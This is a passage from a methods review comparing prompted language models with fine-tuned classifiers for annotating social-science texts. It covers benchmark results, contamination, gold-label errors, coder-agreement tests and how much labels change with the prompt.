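| Pangakis and Wolken | 27 tasks from 11 published studies, coded by people | BERT, 250 training texts | GPT-4 ahead on 18 |
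| Pangakis and Wolken | 14 of the same tasks | BERT, 1,000 training texts | Classifier ahead on 10 |
| Törnberg | A politician's party from one tweet, in 11 countries, checked against the real party | BERT, 10,000 training tweets per country | GPT-4 ahead in 11 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Bucher and Martini's classifiers won by very different margins, here in macro-F1:

| Task | Best fine-tuned classifier | Best of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Always giving the most common label |
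|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of news about the US economy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Support for a Supreme Court nominee | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Anger in German political texts | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Parties' opposition to the EU | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Coders had marked whether each tweet supported or opposed the nominee, Brett Kavanaugh. The prompt asked only for a "positive" or "negative" stance and never mentioned him. A tweet attacking the senators who opposed Kavanaugh is negative in tone but supports him, and the prompt did not specify which of the two to label. The classifier could learn the distinction from hundreds of labelled examples.

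The prompt about the EU had a similar fault. Coders had used three grades: acceptance or neutrality, criticism of policies or demands for reform, and opposition to EU institutions or demands to leave. The prompt's options were instead neutral, "Pro-Leave" and "Very Pro-Leave". A party that wants to reform the EU and stay in it belongs in the middle grade, which held 83 per cent of the texts, but neither "Leave" label describes it.

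The anger scores look like the result of a processing error. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus labelled 15 per cent of the texts correctly and GPT-4 20 per cent, on a two-way task where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Reversing every label would turn 15 per cent into 85, close to the best classifier's 89. A mix-up between "Angry" and "Non-Angry" would explain the low scores better than Bucher and Martini's view that prompting works poorly on specialised tasks. They also tested the classifiers on 200 held-out texts and the prompted models on the full datasets, so the two groups did not label the same texts. Their clearest comparison is on economic news, where the classifier led by 6 points.

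Pangakis and Wolken prepared their prompts more carefully. They started from the instructions given to the original coders, or from the published description where those were unavailable, and revised each prompt after checking GPT-4's errors on 250 labelled texts. They then tested on 1,000 others. GPT-4 usually outperformed BERT trained on 250 texts, when both approaches had used about the same amount of human labelling. When the construct is rare, a classifier has few positive cases to learn from, since 250 texts at 5 per cent prevalence contain only about 12.

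With 1,000 training texts, BERT usually won, although only 14 tasks had enough labels for this test and those tasks may differ from the other 13. Bucher and Martini saw a similar effect when they trained RoBERTa on samples of 50 to 1,000 texts. Its scores rose steeply up to about 200 texts and began to level off after 500. Licht and colleagues found that the number of labels needed for graded scores varies widely between tasks.

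Results varied widely between tasks around these averages. GPT-4's F1 in Pangakis and Wolken's tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, with a median of 0.707. On 9 of the 27 tasks, it missed more than half of the true cases or its positive labels were wrong more often than right. Within one collection of congressional speeches, its F1 was 0.811 on one label and 0.259 on another. A good result on one construct is therefore weak evidence of good performance on another, even with the same texts.

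Törnberg's task suits a prompted model because it depends on general knowledge of politics. No codebook defines what a Republican tweet looks like, and the gold label is the politician's actual party. On 500 tweets from before the 2020 US election, GPT-4 was right on 93.4 per cent and BERT on 80.8 per cent. In one tweet that BERT got wrong, the politician accused Vice President Pence of holding a "superspreader event" and said that Trump had another planned. No word in the tweet is strongly associated with one party, but anyone who follows politics can tell that a Republican is unlikely to have written it.

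The results outside the United States are harder to interpret. The only BERT version Törnberg names is bert-base-uncased, which was trained on English text, but most of the tweets from the other countries were in the local language. GPT-4's lead there may partly reflect this choice of classifier, and in some countries the lead was not statistically significant.

### The same tasks in 2026

In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated 18 of Ziems and colleagues' tasks with 19 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 (*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*). They used the same test texts, gold labels and prompts, and copied the RoBERTa scores from the 2023 results. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for the 17 tasks with a RoBERTa score. Chance is the score from guessing.

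| Task | Chance | RoBERTa, 2023 | Best language model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Indian English | 3.3 | 3.0 | 59.8 |
| Persuasion, conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 75.0 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 75.8 |
| Semantic change | 50.0 | 62.3 | 84.9 |
| Discourse acts | 14.3 | 49.6 | 71.1 |
| Persuasion, single messages | 14.3 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Ideology, single statements | 33.3 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
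| Power | 49.5 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity | 50.0 | 64.6 | 63.0 |
| Ideology, news articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| Humour | 49.5 | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 67.8 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 31.4 |

RoBERTa still leads on 9 of the 17 tasks. Most of the test sets contain about 500 texts, so an accuracy of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The scores on the seven tasks from misinformation to humour are therefore too close to show which approach is better. The prompted models lead clearly on six tasks and RoBERTa on four.

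Prompted models have improved a great deal on most of these tasks. Since 2023, the best prompted score has risen from 32.3 to 59.7 on implicit hate and from 51.5 to 82.6 on the ideology of news articles. But some of the progress since GPT-4 is probably an artefact of how answers were scored. GPT-4 scored 26.9 on misinformation, far below the 50 that guessing would give. Ziems and colleagues scored answers by matching text strings, and GPT-4 probably often replied in a form their program did not recognise.

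The four tasks on which RoBERTa has a clear lead use categories that follow a particular dataset's conventions. In the figurative language task, for instance, a model has to tell similes from metaphors, idioms and sarcasm. Ziems and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned to rely on the words "like" and "as", which mark most similes. The prompted models of 2023 often gave similes the broader label "metaphor".

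The gap on empathy is far larger, and none of the 19 models beat chance. The texts come from online peer support conversations about mental health. RoBERTa scored 71.6 on the same texts, so they must contain cues that predict the labels. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the experts' definition of empathy differs from the one models learn in training. If so, a more capable model would not help unless the prompt explained the definition better. Examples may help a little. In 2023, adding three labelled examples to the prompt raised the score of one of Google's FLAN models from 34.7 to 41.5 on this task, still far behind RoBERTa.

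Ibrahim and Zaki also tested whether the models' confidence showed which labels to trust. They compared JEV, the product that returns a probability for each answer, with the 19 language models, which they asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. JEV's median over 15 tasks was 0.157, better than 16 of the language models. The other three were Claude models, and the best, Opus 5, had a median of 0.066.

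JEV's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on empathy, where it was at least 0.9 for 78 per cent of the texts but only 38 per cent of those labels were correct. On most other tasks, confidence was informative enough to save money. In one test, Ibrahim and Zaki kept JEV's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the remaining texts to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56 per cent as much as sending everything to Gemini, with a median accuracy of 0.674 against 0.678. Researchers would need some gold labels for each construct to find out whether JEV's confidence is informative for it.

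### How fair the comparisons are

The last column of the table favours prompting because it reports the best of 19 models on each task, chosen with the test labels. If all 19 had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and made independent errors, the highest score on 500 texts would be about 4 points too high. In practice their errors overlap, so the overestimate is smaller, but a researcher has to choose one model before seeing the test labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score of the 19, and RoBERTa beats it on 10 of the 17 tasks.

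Ibrahim and Zaki also left out answers that their program could not read as one of the options. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 312 such answers on 7,977 texts. A classifier always returns one of the classes, and a researcher who needs a label for every text cannot skip those without a readable answer.

Head-to-head tests often use labelled data to tune only one of the two methods. Ziems and colleagues searched up to 64 combinations of settings for RoBERTa and kept the one that scored best on the validation set. Their prompts used no labelled data and, by their account, approximate what someone without AI expertise might write. They describe the RoBERTa scores as a point of comparison, not a fair contest between methods.

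Fitting a cutoff for only one method has a similar effect. In Chen's tests on depression ratings, the leading method changed with the cutoffs. GPT-4 had high recall and low precision in Pangakis and Wolken's tests, so a stricter cutoff would probably have helped on some tasks, but GPT-4 gave only yes-or-no answers, with no score to apply a cutoff to. A fairer design would use the same labelled texts to train the classifier and to revise the language model's prompt and fit its cutoff.

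The 2026 comparison used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, without retraining it. A newer encoder might do better. On Bucher and Martini's EU task, for example, DeBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for RoBERTa-large.

Some of the 2023 training runs also seem to have failed. RoBERTa scored 33.3 on persuasion in conversations, exactly what a classifier would get on a balanced two-way task by giving every text the same label. It scored 36.1 on stance, barely above chance, although Ziems and colleagues cite a trained stance classifier from 2016 with an F1 of 67.8. Compared with that classifier, the language models' lead on stance would shrink from about 40 points to about 8. RoBERTa also scored no better than guessing on the features of Indian English, so three of the prompted models' six clear wins are over classifiers that had learned almost nothing.

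A benchmark is contaminated if its test texts and their gold labels were in a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, which makes its score a poor measure of how well it would label new texts. Ibrahim and Zaki say they cannot rule out contamination in their tests. All 18 tasks are public and older than the models they tested. Developers rarely publish a list of their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check directly.

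The emotion scores suggest that contamination can matter. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran several small open models built to imitate JEV. One of them, decider-2b, with about 2 billion parameters, scored only 33.8 on implicit hate, far behind the large models, but 81.0 on emotion, well ahead of both RoBERTa and the best large model, Claude Opus 5. Its developer may have trained it on this popular public emotion dataset or on a similar one with the same categories. In 2023 a FLAN model, which Google had trained on many tasks, scored 70.8 on emotion, higher than any of the 19 language models of 2026.

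Test labels that leak into pretraining data mainly help prompted models. RoBERTa's pretraining ended before several of these datasets existed, and researchers fine-tune it on texts outside the test set. Contamination may therefore have inflated some of the prompted models' wins, but it doesn't cast doubt on RoBERTa's.

To avoid testing GPT-4 on labels it might have seen in training, Pangakis and Wolken used only datasets that their owners kept behind a password or sent on request. A model may have seen some of the tweets or speeches, but it is very unlikely to have seen the labels. They suggest that GPT-4's scores may be lower than in earlier studies for this reason, though their tasks may also have been harder. Nobody has published a similar test of 2026 models on these datasets. Researchers can create an uncontaminated test for their own project by hand-labeling part of an unpublished collection.

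The tweets Törnberg used were public and came with the politicians' names, so GPT-4 could have recalled some of the politicians instead of inferring their party. The supplement contains a parallel analysis of randomly selected users whose party was not public, to check that GPT-4 performs about as well on them.

Törnberg argues that benchmarks with human gold labels favour fine-tuned classifiers. These classifiers are trained on labels from the same coders who labelled the test data, so they can learn the coders' mistakes and be scored as correct when they repeat them.

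For example, suppose coders mislabel 10 of 100 test speeches because they consistently count satire of populists as populism. A prompted model that labels every speech correctly agrees with the coders on 90. A fine-tuned classifier that copies 8 of their 10 mistakes and makes 5 errors of its own on the other speeches agrees with them on 93. The classifier scores higher on the benchmark, although it labels only 87 speeches correctly. Random coding errors do not have this effect, because the classifier cannot learn to predict them.

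Some gold labels in these benchmarks are clearly wrong. Ziems and colleagues read 50 emotion texts on which every model they examined had disagreed with the gold label, and judged at least 18 of the gold labels to be mistakes. Others were debatable. For example, a message praising "the sweet team" for an accomplishment had the gold label love, so a model that answered joy was marked wrong. Fine-tuning lets a classifier learn which label the dataset uses for such messages, which a prompted model has to guess.

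Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Coders often apply an unwritten rule consistently, such as counting labour strikes as protests. If the rule reflects the researcher's concept, the classifier should learn it and the prompt is incomplete without it. If it doesn't, the classifier reproduces the coders' bias. Benchmark scores can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to reread the texts on which the classifier and the prompted model disagree, ideally without knowing which of them produced each label.

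### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

Researchers can also combine the two methods by prompting a language model to label a few thousand texts, fine-tuning a small classifier on those labels, and running the classifier on the rest of the collection. Törnberg suggests this for very large collections. No one has to label the training data by hand, the classifier can run on the researcher's own computer, and its labels stay reproducible after a company withdraws the language model.

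Training a classifier on a language model's labels can cost far less than having the model label every text. At the prices that Ibrahim and Zaki measured, Claude Opus 5 would cost about $61,000 to label 10 million texts like theirs and about $30 to label 5,000 training texts. Cheap models have weakened the case for training a classifier. JEV would label all 10 million texts for about $270, though it trailed the best language model for each task by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points. A researcher would have to test on gold labels whether a classifier trained on Opus 5's labels does better than JEV.

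A classifier trained on a language model's labels learns the patterns in those labels, including systematic errors such as treating every angry speech as populist. It may average out occasional random errors and end up slightly more accurate than the language model.

Agreement between a language model and a fine-tuned classifier is not evidence that either is right. Suppose the language model's yes-or-no labels match the gold labels on 85 per cent of texts, and the classifier matches the language model on 95 per cent. On the 5 per cent where they differ, one is right and the other wrong. The classifier's own accuracy could be as high as 90 per cent, if the language model is wrong on all of those texts, or as low as 80 per cent, if it is right on all of them. The two could still agree on 95 per cent of texts if the language model were right on only 60 per cent.

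If a researcher trains a classifier on some of a language model's labels and tests it on the rest, the test measures how well the classifier imitates the model. Measuring the classifier's accuracy requires human labels. A classifier trained on human labels is a more useful check on a prompted model, because its errors have a different source. The texts on which the two disagree are a good place for coders to start rereading, although both could still be wrong where they agree.

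## Comparisons with human coders and with outside facts

Whether a correlation or F1 score is good enough depends on how well human coders agree with each other. Suppose a model's populism ratings correlate at 0.70 with the coders' average grade. That is a poor result if each coder's grades correlate at 0.90 with those of the rest of the team, but a good one if a typical coder reaches only 0.60. Researchers can therefore measure how well one coder agrees with the others and hold the model to the same standard.

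### Leaving one coder out

Asirvatham and colleagues made this comparison on data that several people had graded. It works as follows:

1. Set one coder aside and average the other coders' grades for each text.
2. Calculate the correlation between those averages and the grades of the coder set aside.
3. Repeat this for every coder and average the correlations. The result is the human benchmark.
4. Calculate the correlation between the model's ratings and the average grade of all the coders.
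5. Test whether the model's correlation differs from the human benchmark by more than chance would explain.

An invented example shows how coders' errors limit these correlations. Half of the speeches in a collection deserve a 4 for populism and half deserve an 8. Each of five coders grades every speech either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, at random. On average, the correlations would be:

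| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One coder with the average of the other four | 0.63 |
| A model as noisy as one coder, with the average of all five | 0.65 |
| A perfect model with one coder | 0.71 |
| A perfect model with the average of all five | 0.91 |

The general formula is:

correlation = 1 / √[(1 + e) × (1 + c / k)]

Here e is the error variance of the coder or model under test, c is the error variance of each reference coder, and k is the number of reference coders. Both variances are measured as multiples of the variance of the true grades. In the example, the errors vary as much as the true grades, so c is 1. For one coder compared with four others, the formula gives 1 / √(2 × 1.25) = 0.63.

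Even a perfect model falls short of 1, because the reference contains the coders' errors, but it does far better than any single coder. In the example, a model that matched a typical coder would be far below the possible 0.91. Asirvatham and colleagues nonetheless argue that GPT-5's correlations are about as high as they can be, because individual raters do no better.

Their procedure also slightly favours the model, because it compares the model with the average of all the coders but each coder with the average of the others. This is why the model gets 0.65 and a human coder 0.63 when they are equally noisy. With only two coders, the figures would be 0.58 and 0.50.

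### GPT-5 against individual raters

Asirvatham and colleagues used three datasets. In the first, people rated the formality of sentences from news, blogs, emails and question forums. In the second, online workers rated the politeness of messages from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. In the third, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), country experts grade political institutions such as the freedom of the press.

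| | GPT-5 with the raters' average | One rater with the other raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.751 | 0.826 |
| Politeness | 0.523 | 0.446 |
| Democracy, average of 21 measures | 0.714 | 0.570 |

GPT-5 did significantly better than individual raters on 13 of the 23 attributes and significantly worse on 3, with no significant difference on the other 7.

However, 12 of the 13 wins are on democracy measures, for which GPT-5 did not read any text. The prompt contained a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and a request for a rating. The result is impressive as a test of historical knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 codes documents. V-Dem's scores are also public, so the model may have partly recalled them.

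Asirvatham and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely because the much smaller GPT-5 mini did nearly as well, with an average of 0.676. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, fell to 0.379 and did worse than the experts on all 21 measures. Its scores for formality and politeness dropped much less. One would expect this pattern if the democracy ratings depend on how many facts a model has stored.

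On the two attributes that required reading, GPT-5 came out ahead on politeness and behind on the other. Its lead on politeness is probably real. If five people rated each message, the formula above implies that a model as noisy as one rater would score about 0.46, still below GPT-5's 0.523, and a perfect model would score about 0.83.

### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who wants to replace coders with a model needs a decision rule as well as a correlation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one:

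1. At least three coders label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one coder aside. For each text, they calculate the share of the remaining coders who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the coder set aside.
3. The model gets a point for each text where its share is at least as high as the coder's. The coder gets a point where theirs is at least as high as the model's, so both get one for a tie.
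4. The researcher tests whether the model's proportion of points is significantly higher than the coder's proportion minus an allowance, ε.
5. They repeat this for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

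A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose it ties with a coder on 70 of 100 texts, does better on 12 and does worse on 18. The model's proportion of points is 0.82 and the coder's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model passes because its proportion is significantly above 0.68 (p = 0.006). It fails with an allowance of 0.1, since its proportion isn't significantly above 0.78 (p = 0.23).

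In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should choose the allowance before they see the results, as they would a cutoff.

With the recommended allowances, at least one of the six models from 2024 passed on nine of the ten datasets, sometimes only after the researchers added labelled examples to the prompt. The task closest to political science used yes-or-no questions about how news articles framed climate change. On that task, GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 80 per cent of the time and won against all four trained annotators.

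Results varied a lot within datasets. In one, coders had judged chatbot replies to queer young people on ten aspects of emotional support. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects.

The basic test is also too easy to pass when a construct is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 speeches are populist and three coders agree on all of them. A program that always answers "no" misses all 5 populist speeches, but it ties with each coder on the other 95 and so scores 0.95. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.90, and the program passes because its score is significantly higher.

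Calderon and colleagues saw a similar result when models rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. Human raters gave the top score 89 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, passed the test because its scores were similarly skewed, while better models gave the top score only about 30 per cent of the time. For such data they recommend a version of the test that gives more weight to texts with rare labels.

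The test is also easier to pass when the human coders label carelessly, because a mediocre model can then match the group better than a typical coder does. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the coders agreed and to use a small allowance if agreement was low.

In many projects each coder labels different texts, so it is hard to compare one coder with the rest. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test for this situation. The test repeatedly draws a sample of texts with a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and checks whether agreement stays close to the all-human group's. About 100 texts are often enough. In experiments on real data, models passed in about half the setups, depending mainly on the task.

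### More than a thousand yes-or-no tasks

The broadest evidence for label-free scoring is a benchmark by Asirvatham and colleagues. They started with about 317,000 text datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and kept those with human labels and open licences. A language model then screened out unsuitable ones, leaving 338 datasets. From these they drew 1,141 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a news article is about sport. GPT-5 wrote the definition of each label, and nobody adjusted the prompt for individual tasks.

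| Model | Median accuracy | Middle half of tasks | Median F1 | Middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.635 | 0.525–0.780 | 0.584 | 0.428–0.734 |
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.680–0.905 | 0.776 | 0.616–0.887 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.850 | 0.700–0.935 | 0.800 | 0.655–0.912 |
| GPT-5 | 0.850 | 0.714–0.945 | 0.824 | 0.677–0.932 |

These are good results for a method that uses no training or tuning. Because the selection procedure was largely automatic, they are unlikely to be just a few favourable examples.

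There are still reasons for caution. Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Mokski did the work while there, OpenAI supported the research, and the benchmark tested only OpenAI's models. The main reported measure is accuracy, which can be high for a rare class even if a model finds few of its cases. GPT-5's F1 was below 0.677 on a quarter of the tasks.

No task had more than 200 texts, so an accuracy of 0.85 on one task has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. This hardly affects the median over 1,141 tasks, but it means some of the weakest and strongest results are partly luck.

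A researcher with a new construct also can't tell from the benchmark whether the models will do well or badly on their task. Asirvatham and colleagues found that the models' own estimates of a task's difficulty are a partial guide. They write in their paper that checking a small sample by hand is useful but "not necessary in many cases". In slides they presented in May 2026, they state that "validation remains necessary". The later statement fits the results better, since GPT-5's accuracy was below 0.714 on a quarter of the tasks.

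### Before and after the training cutoff

Models may have seen public datasets and their labels during training, so Asirvatham and colleagues compared accuracy on datasets posted before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If memorised labels were a major source of accuracy, models should be less accurate on the newer datasets.

GPT-5's mean accuracy was 0.814 on 716 earlier tasks and 0.806 on 425 later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.5. None of the eight models that could be compared showed a significant difference between the two sets.

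This is good evidence that memorised labels do not explain most of the accuracy, though a drop of a few points is still possible. The averages could also hide a few famous datasets whose labels a model has memorised. A dataset may have been on another website before it appeared on Hugging Face, although Asirvatham and colleagues checked a sample and found little sign of this.

The result was the same for film reviews. GPT models read user reviews from Metacritic and estimated each reviewer's score out of 100. The leading models' estimates had a correlation above 0.7 with the real scores, and the correlation was no lower for reviews written after the June 2024 cutoff. Word-counting methods did much worse.

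### Outcomes that coders did not produce

The Metacritic score comes from the person who wrote the review, so the test doesn't depend on coders' judgement. The test is fairly easy, though, because reviewers write largely to explain their scores. Other outside facts are less directly connected to the text.

Asirvatham and colleagues had a model with web search write a report on consumer habits in each US county. They then rated the reports for residents' willingness to borrow money and compared the ratings with average credit scores. The two were closely related. The credit data came out after the models' training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised it.

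The county test checks the searching, the writing and the rating together, so it can't show which of them produced the match. A model could also have guessed from what it knew about a county's income or politics, though Asirvatham and colleagues found little sign of such guessing in separate experiments.

Emotions allow a more direct test, because writers know what they felt and readers can only infer it. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) used 1,200 short descriptions of emotional events. The writers had rated their own experience from 1 to 5 on 21 questions, such as how sudden the event was and how much they had caused it. Five readers had guessed the writers' ratings of each event, and Ruder and colleagues had GPT-4 do the same.

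GPT-4 came closer to the writers' ratings than individual readers did on all 21 questions, with an average RMSE of 1.45 against 1.57. A RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on such data reached 1.40. None of these errors is small for a five-point scale. If the writers' ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, answering 3 every time would give an RMSE of 1.41. GPT-4 did better than this on a few questions, such as whether the event was pleasant (1.11) and whether it broke laws or social norms (1.08).

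Using the most common answer among the five readers reduced their error to 0.99, compared with 1.12 for the most common answer among five GPT-4 runs. Many of the readers' mistakes cancel out because different people make different ones, while runs of the same model mostly repeat the same mistakes. A model that beats one coder may therefore still be a poor replacement for a panel.

The improvement from averaging GPT-4's runs, from an error of 1.61 to 1.12, is also suspiciously large. In an earlier test, GPT-4's runs differed from one another by only 0.61. If they were that similar here, averaging them would have reduced the error only to about 1.56, so the 1.12 may be due to how the researchers calculated it.

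Researchers can also check whether model ratings predict people's behaviour. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife" for familiarity, ease of understanding and how readily they evoke an image. They repeated the analyses of three earlier studies, replacing the human ratings with model ratings. The model ratings were about as good as the human ratings at predicting how quickly people judged whether a metaphor made sense and the electrical activity in their brains as they read. Model ratings agreed less with human ratings for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or on movement.

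### When the coders disagree or are wrong

Some disagreement between coders comes from carelessness, and averaging several coders' ratings reduces its effect. Some reflects real differences in how people read a text. Five people rated the politeness of the message "No, I didn't know that. Where does this 'rule' come from?" Their ratings, converted to a 0–100 scale, ranged from 12.5 to 70.8 and averaged 41. GPT-5 rated the message 48. None of the five is obviously mistaken, since the message can be read as a sincere question or as sarcasm.

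For a construct such as offensiveness, agreement with the average rating shows that a model captures how a typical member of that group of raters would react, but not that it would match a different group. The average also doesn't show how much the raters disagreed, so researchers studying which messages offend some readers need the individual ratings.

Averaging can't remove mistakes that the coders share, such as reading satire of populists as populism. Ziems and colleagues found errors in gold labels when they reread disputed emotion labels, and Licht and colleagues found signs of errors in scores built from human comparisons in a small blind test.

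An experiment that checked answers against a known outcome supports the same conclusion. Asirvatham and colleagues asked a model and one person to predict which of two arguments on Reddit had proved more persuasive. The model was right 68.5 per cent of the time and the person 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 150 cases and one human judge, the gap could be due to chance, but the experiment does show that a model can disagree with a person and be right.

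Errors in the gold labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and a model agrees with 85 per cent of all the labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the coders', it is right on about 94 per cent of the texts. If it makes all of the same mistakes as the coders, it is right on only 75 per cent.

Rereading only the disputed texts can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it. For example, if a model and the gold labels agree on 170 of 200 speeches, and careful rereading of the other 30 supports the model on 12, its measured accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.91. But if the model and the coders made the same mistake on 10 of the 170 speeches, its true accuracy is 0.86. A fair check also needs a random sample of the texts on which the model and the coders agree, reread by people who don't know the labels.

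## Repeating the measurement with other runs, prompts and models

A score that matches human coders well may still depend on how the question was worded or which model was available at the time, so a second researcher studying the same texts could get different labels. Researchers check for this by repeating the measurement and changing one thing at a time.

| | What changes | Usual statistic |
|---|---|---|
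| Run reliability | Nothing: the same model gets the same prompt again | Krippendorff's alpha across the runs |
| Prompt reliability | The wording of the question | Share of texts with the same label under both wordings, or the correlation between two sets of ratings |
| Model reliability | The model | Cohen's kappa between two models' labels, or alpha across several models |

These statistics treat each run, prompt or model as a coder. They cost little because they need no gold labels, but they can't show whether the models' labels are right.

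### Stable runs with unstable prompts

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is this speech populist?" about each of 100 speeches, and a colleague asks the same model "Does this speech contain populist rhetoric?" about the same speeches. The model labels 30 speeches populist for the researcher and 50 for the colleague, with 27 on both lists. Each then runs the same prompt again, and one label changes in each repeat.

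| Comparison | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's prompt, run 1 and run 2 | 99 of 100 | 0.98 |
| Colleague's prompt, run 1 and run 2 | 99 of 100 | 0.98 |
| Researcher's prompt and colleague's prompt, run 1 | 74 of 100 | 0.48 |

Both could truthfully report almost perfect reliability across runs, yet one would report that 30 per cent of the speeches are populist and the other 50 per cent. The word "contain" may explain the gap, since it means a single populist passage is enough for a speech to be labelled populist.

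Runs often agree because researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, and at 0 it picks the most probable one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, every run returns "yes". At a temperature of 1, two runs would match about half the time, because 0.51² + 0.49² ≈ 0.50. Agreement at a temperature of 0 therefore doesn't show how close the decision was, and a slight rewording that lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.49 would change the label in every run.

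Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, sent identical prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0 and got some different labels. How much the labels varied depended on the model and the prompt. The usual explanation is that a company's servers process many requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the answer when two labels are almost equally likely.

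### Twenty wordings of the same question

To measure prompt reliability, Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote ten formal and ten conversational versions of the instruction for each of two tasks. GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled every text with every version at a temperature of 0. In one task, the models classified 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer required, such as a person or a location. In the other, they graded 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on the site's six-step scale of truthfulness.

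For each of the 190 pairs of prompts, Liu calculated a pairwise agreement rate:

agreement = texts with the same label under both prompts / all texts

On TREC, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 with the worst prompt to 0.808 with the best, and Llama's from 0.392 to 0.756. GPT-4o mini's best prompt told it to "examine the meaning of the question" and identify the expected type of answer. Its worst prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Both listed the six categories without defining them. Given the gap in accuracy, these two prompts must have produced different labels for at least 26 per cent of the questions. On average, two of GPT-4o mini's prompts gave the same label to about 71 per cent of the questions.

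Liu concludes that models are more stable on PolitiFact, where they can rely on stored facts, but this depends on the measure. The main measure gives partial credit for nearby grades, so two labels that are two steps apart still score 0.6. On this measure, Llama's agreement with PolitiFact's own grades averaged 0.709 and hardly varied between prompts. Giving every statement the same middle grade would score 0.70 if the grades are evenly spaced. When Liu counted only identical grades, pairs of prompts agreed on 46 to 71 per cent of the statements, so even the best pair did no better than GPT-4o mini's average pair on TREC.

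One person wrote all the prompts, and Liu expects prompts by different researchers to vary more.

### Prompts that contain different information

Gunes and colleagues varied the content and length of the prompt. They tested all eight combinations of including or leaving out label descriptions, short notes about the task, and labelled examples. The models sorted titles of bills in the US Congress by policy topic, and classified survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. People had labelled the survey answers after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those labels.

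The results are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. On the bills, with one title per request, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.702 with the least detailed prompt to 0.761 with the most detailed, and Gemini's rose from 0.711 to 0.773. Adding label descriptions alone produced most of this gain. On the survey answers, the same change in prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.494 to 0.891.

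Some of the weak scores arose because the model assigned a label at the wrong overall rate. In one case, the prompt's only extra component was a note to expect about 75 per cent neutral answers, an estimate from an earlier hand-labelled sample. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it still labelled more than half of the answers emotional, although people had given that label to only about a quarter.

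The number of texts in a request also affected the scores. With the barest prompt, Gemini's score on the survey answers rose from 0.494 with one answer per request to 0.767 with ten and 0.882 with 300. Gemini may have judged each answer partly by comparison with the others. If so, an answer's label depends on which other answers the researcher sends with it. With the fullest prompt, however, the score fell from 0.909 with ten answers to 0.834 with 300.

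### Different models, examples and prompt styles

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, also compared models. They ran six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four political science tasks:

- rating how strongly speakers in the Council of the European Union approved of a proposal (1,110 contributions)
- judging how near or distant European Parliament speeches made climate impacts seem (1,037 sentences)
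- judging whether news about the US economy was positive or negative (420 article segments)
- assigning New Zealand parliamentary speeches to eight topics (4,165 speeches)

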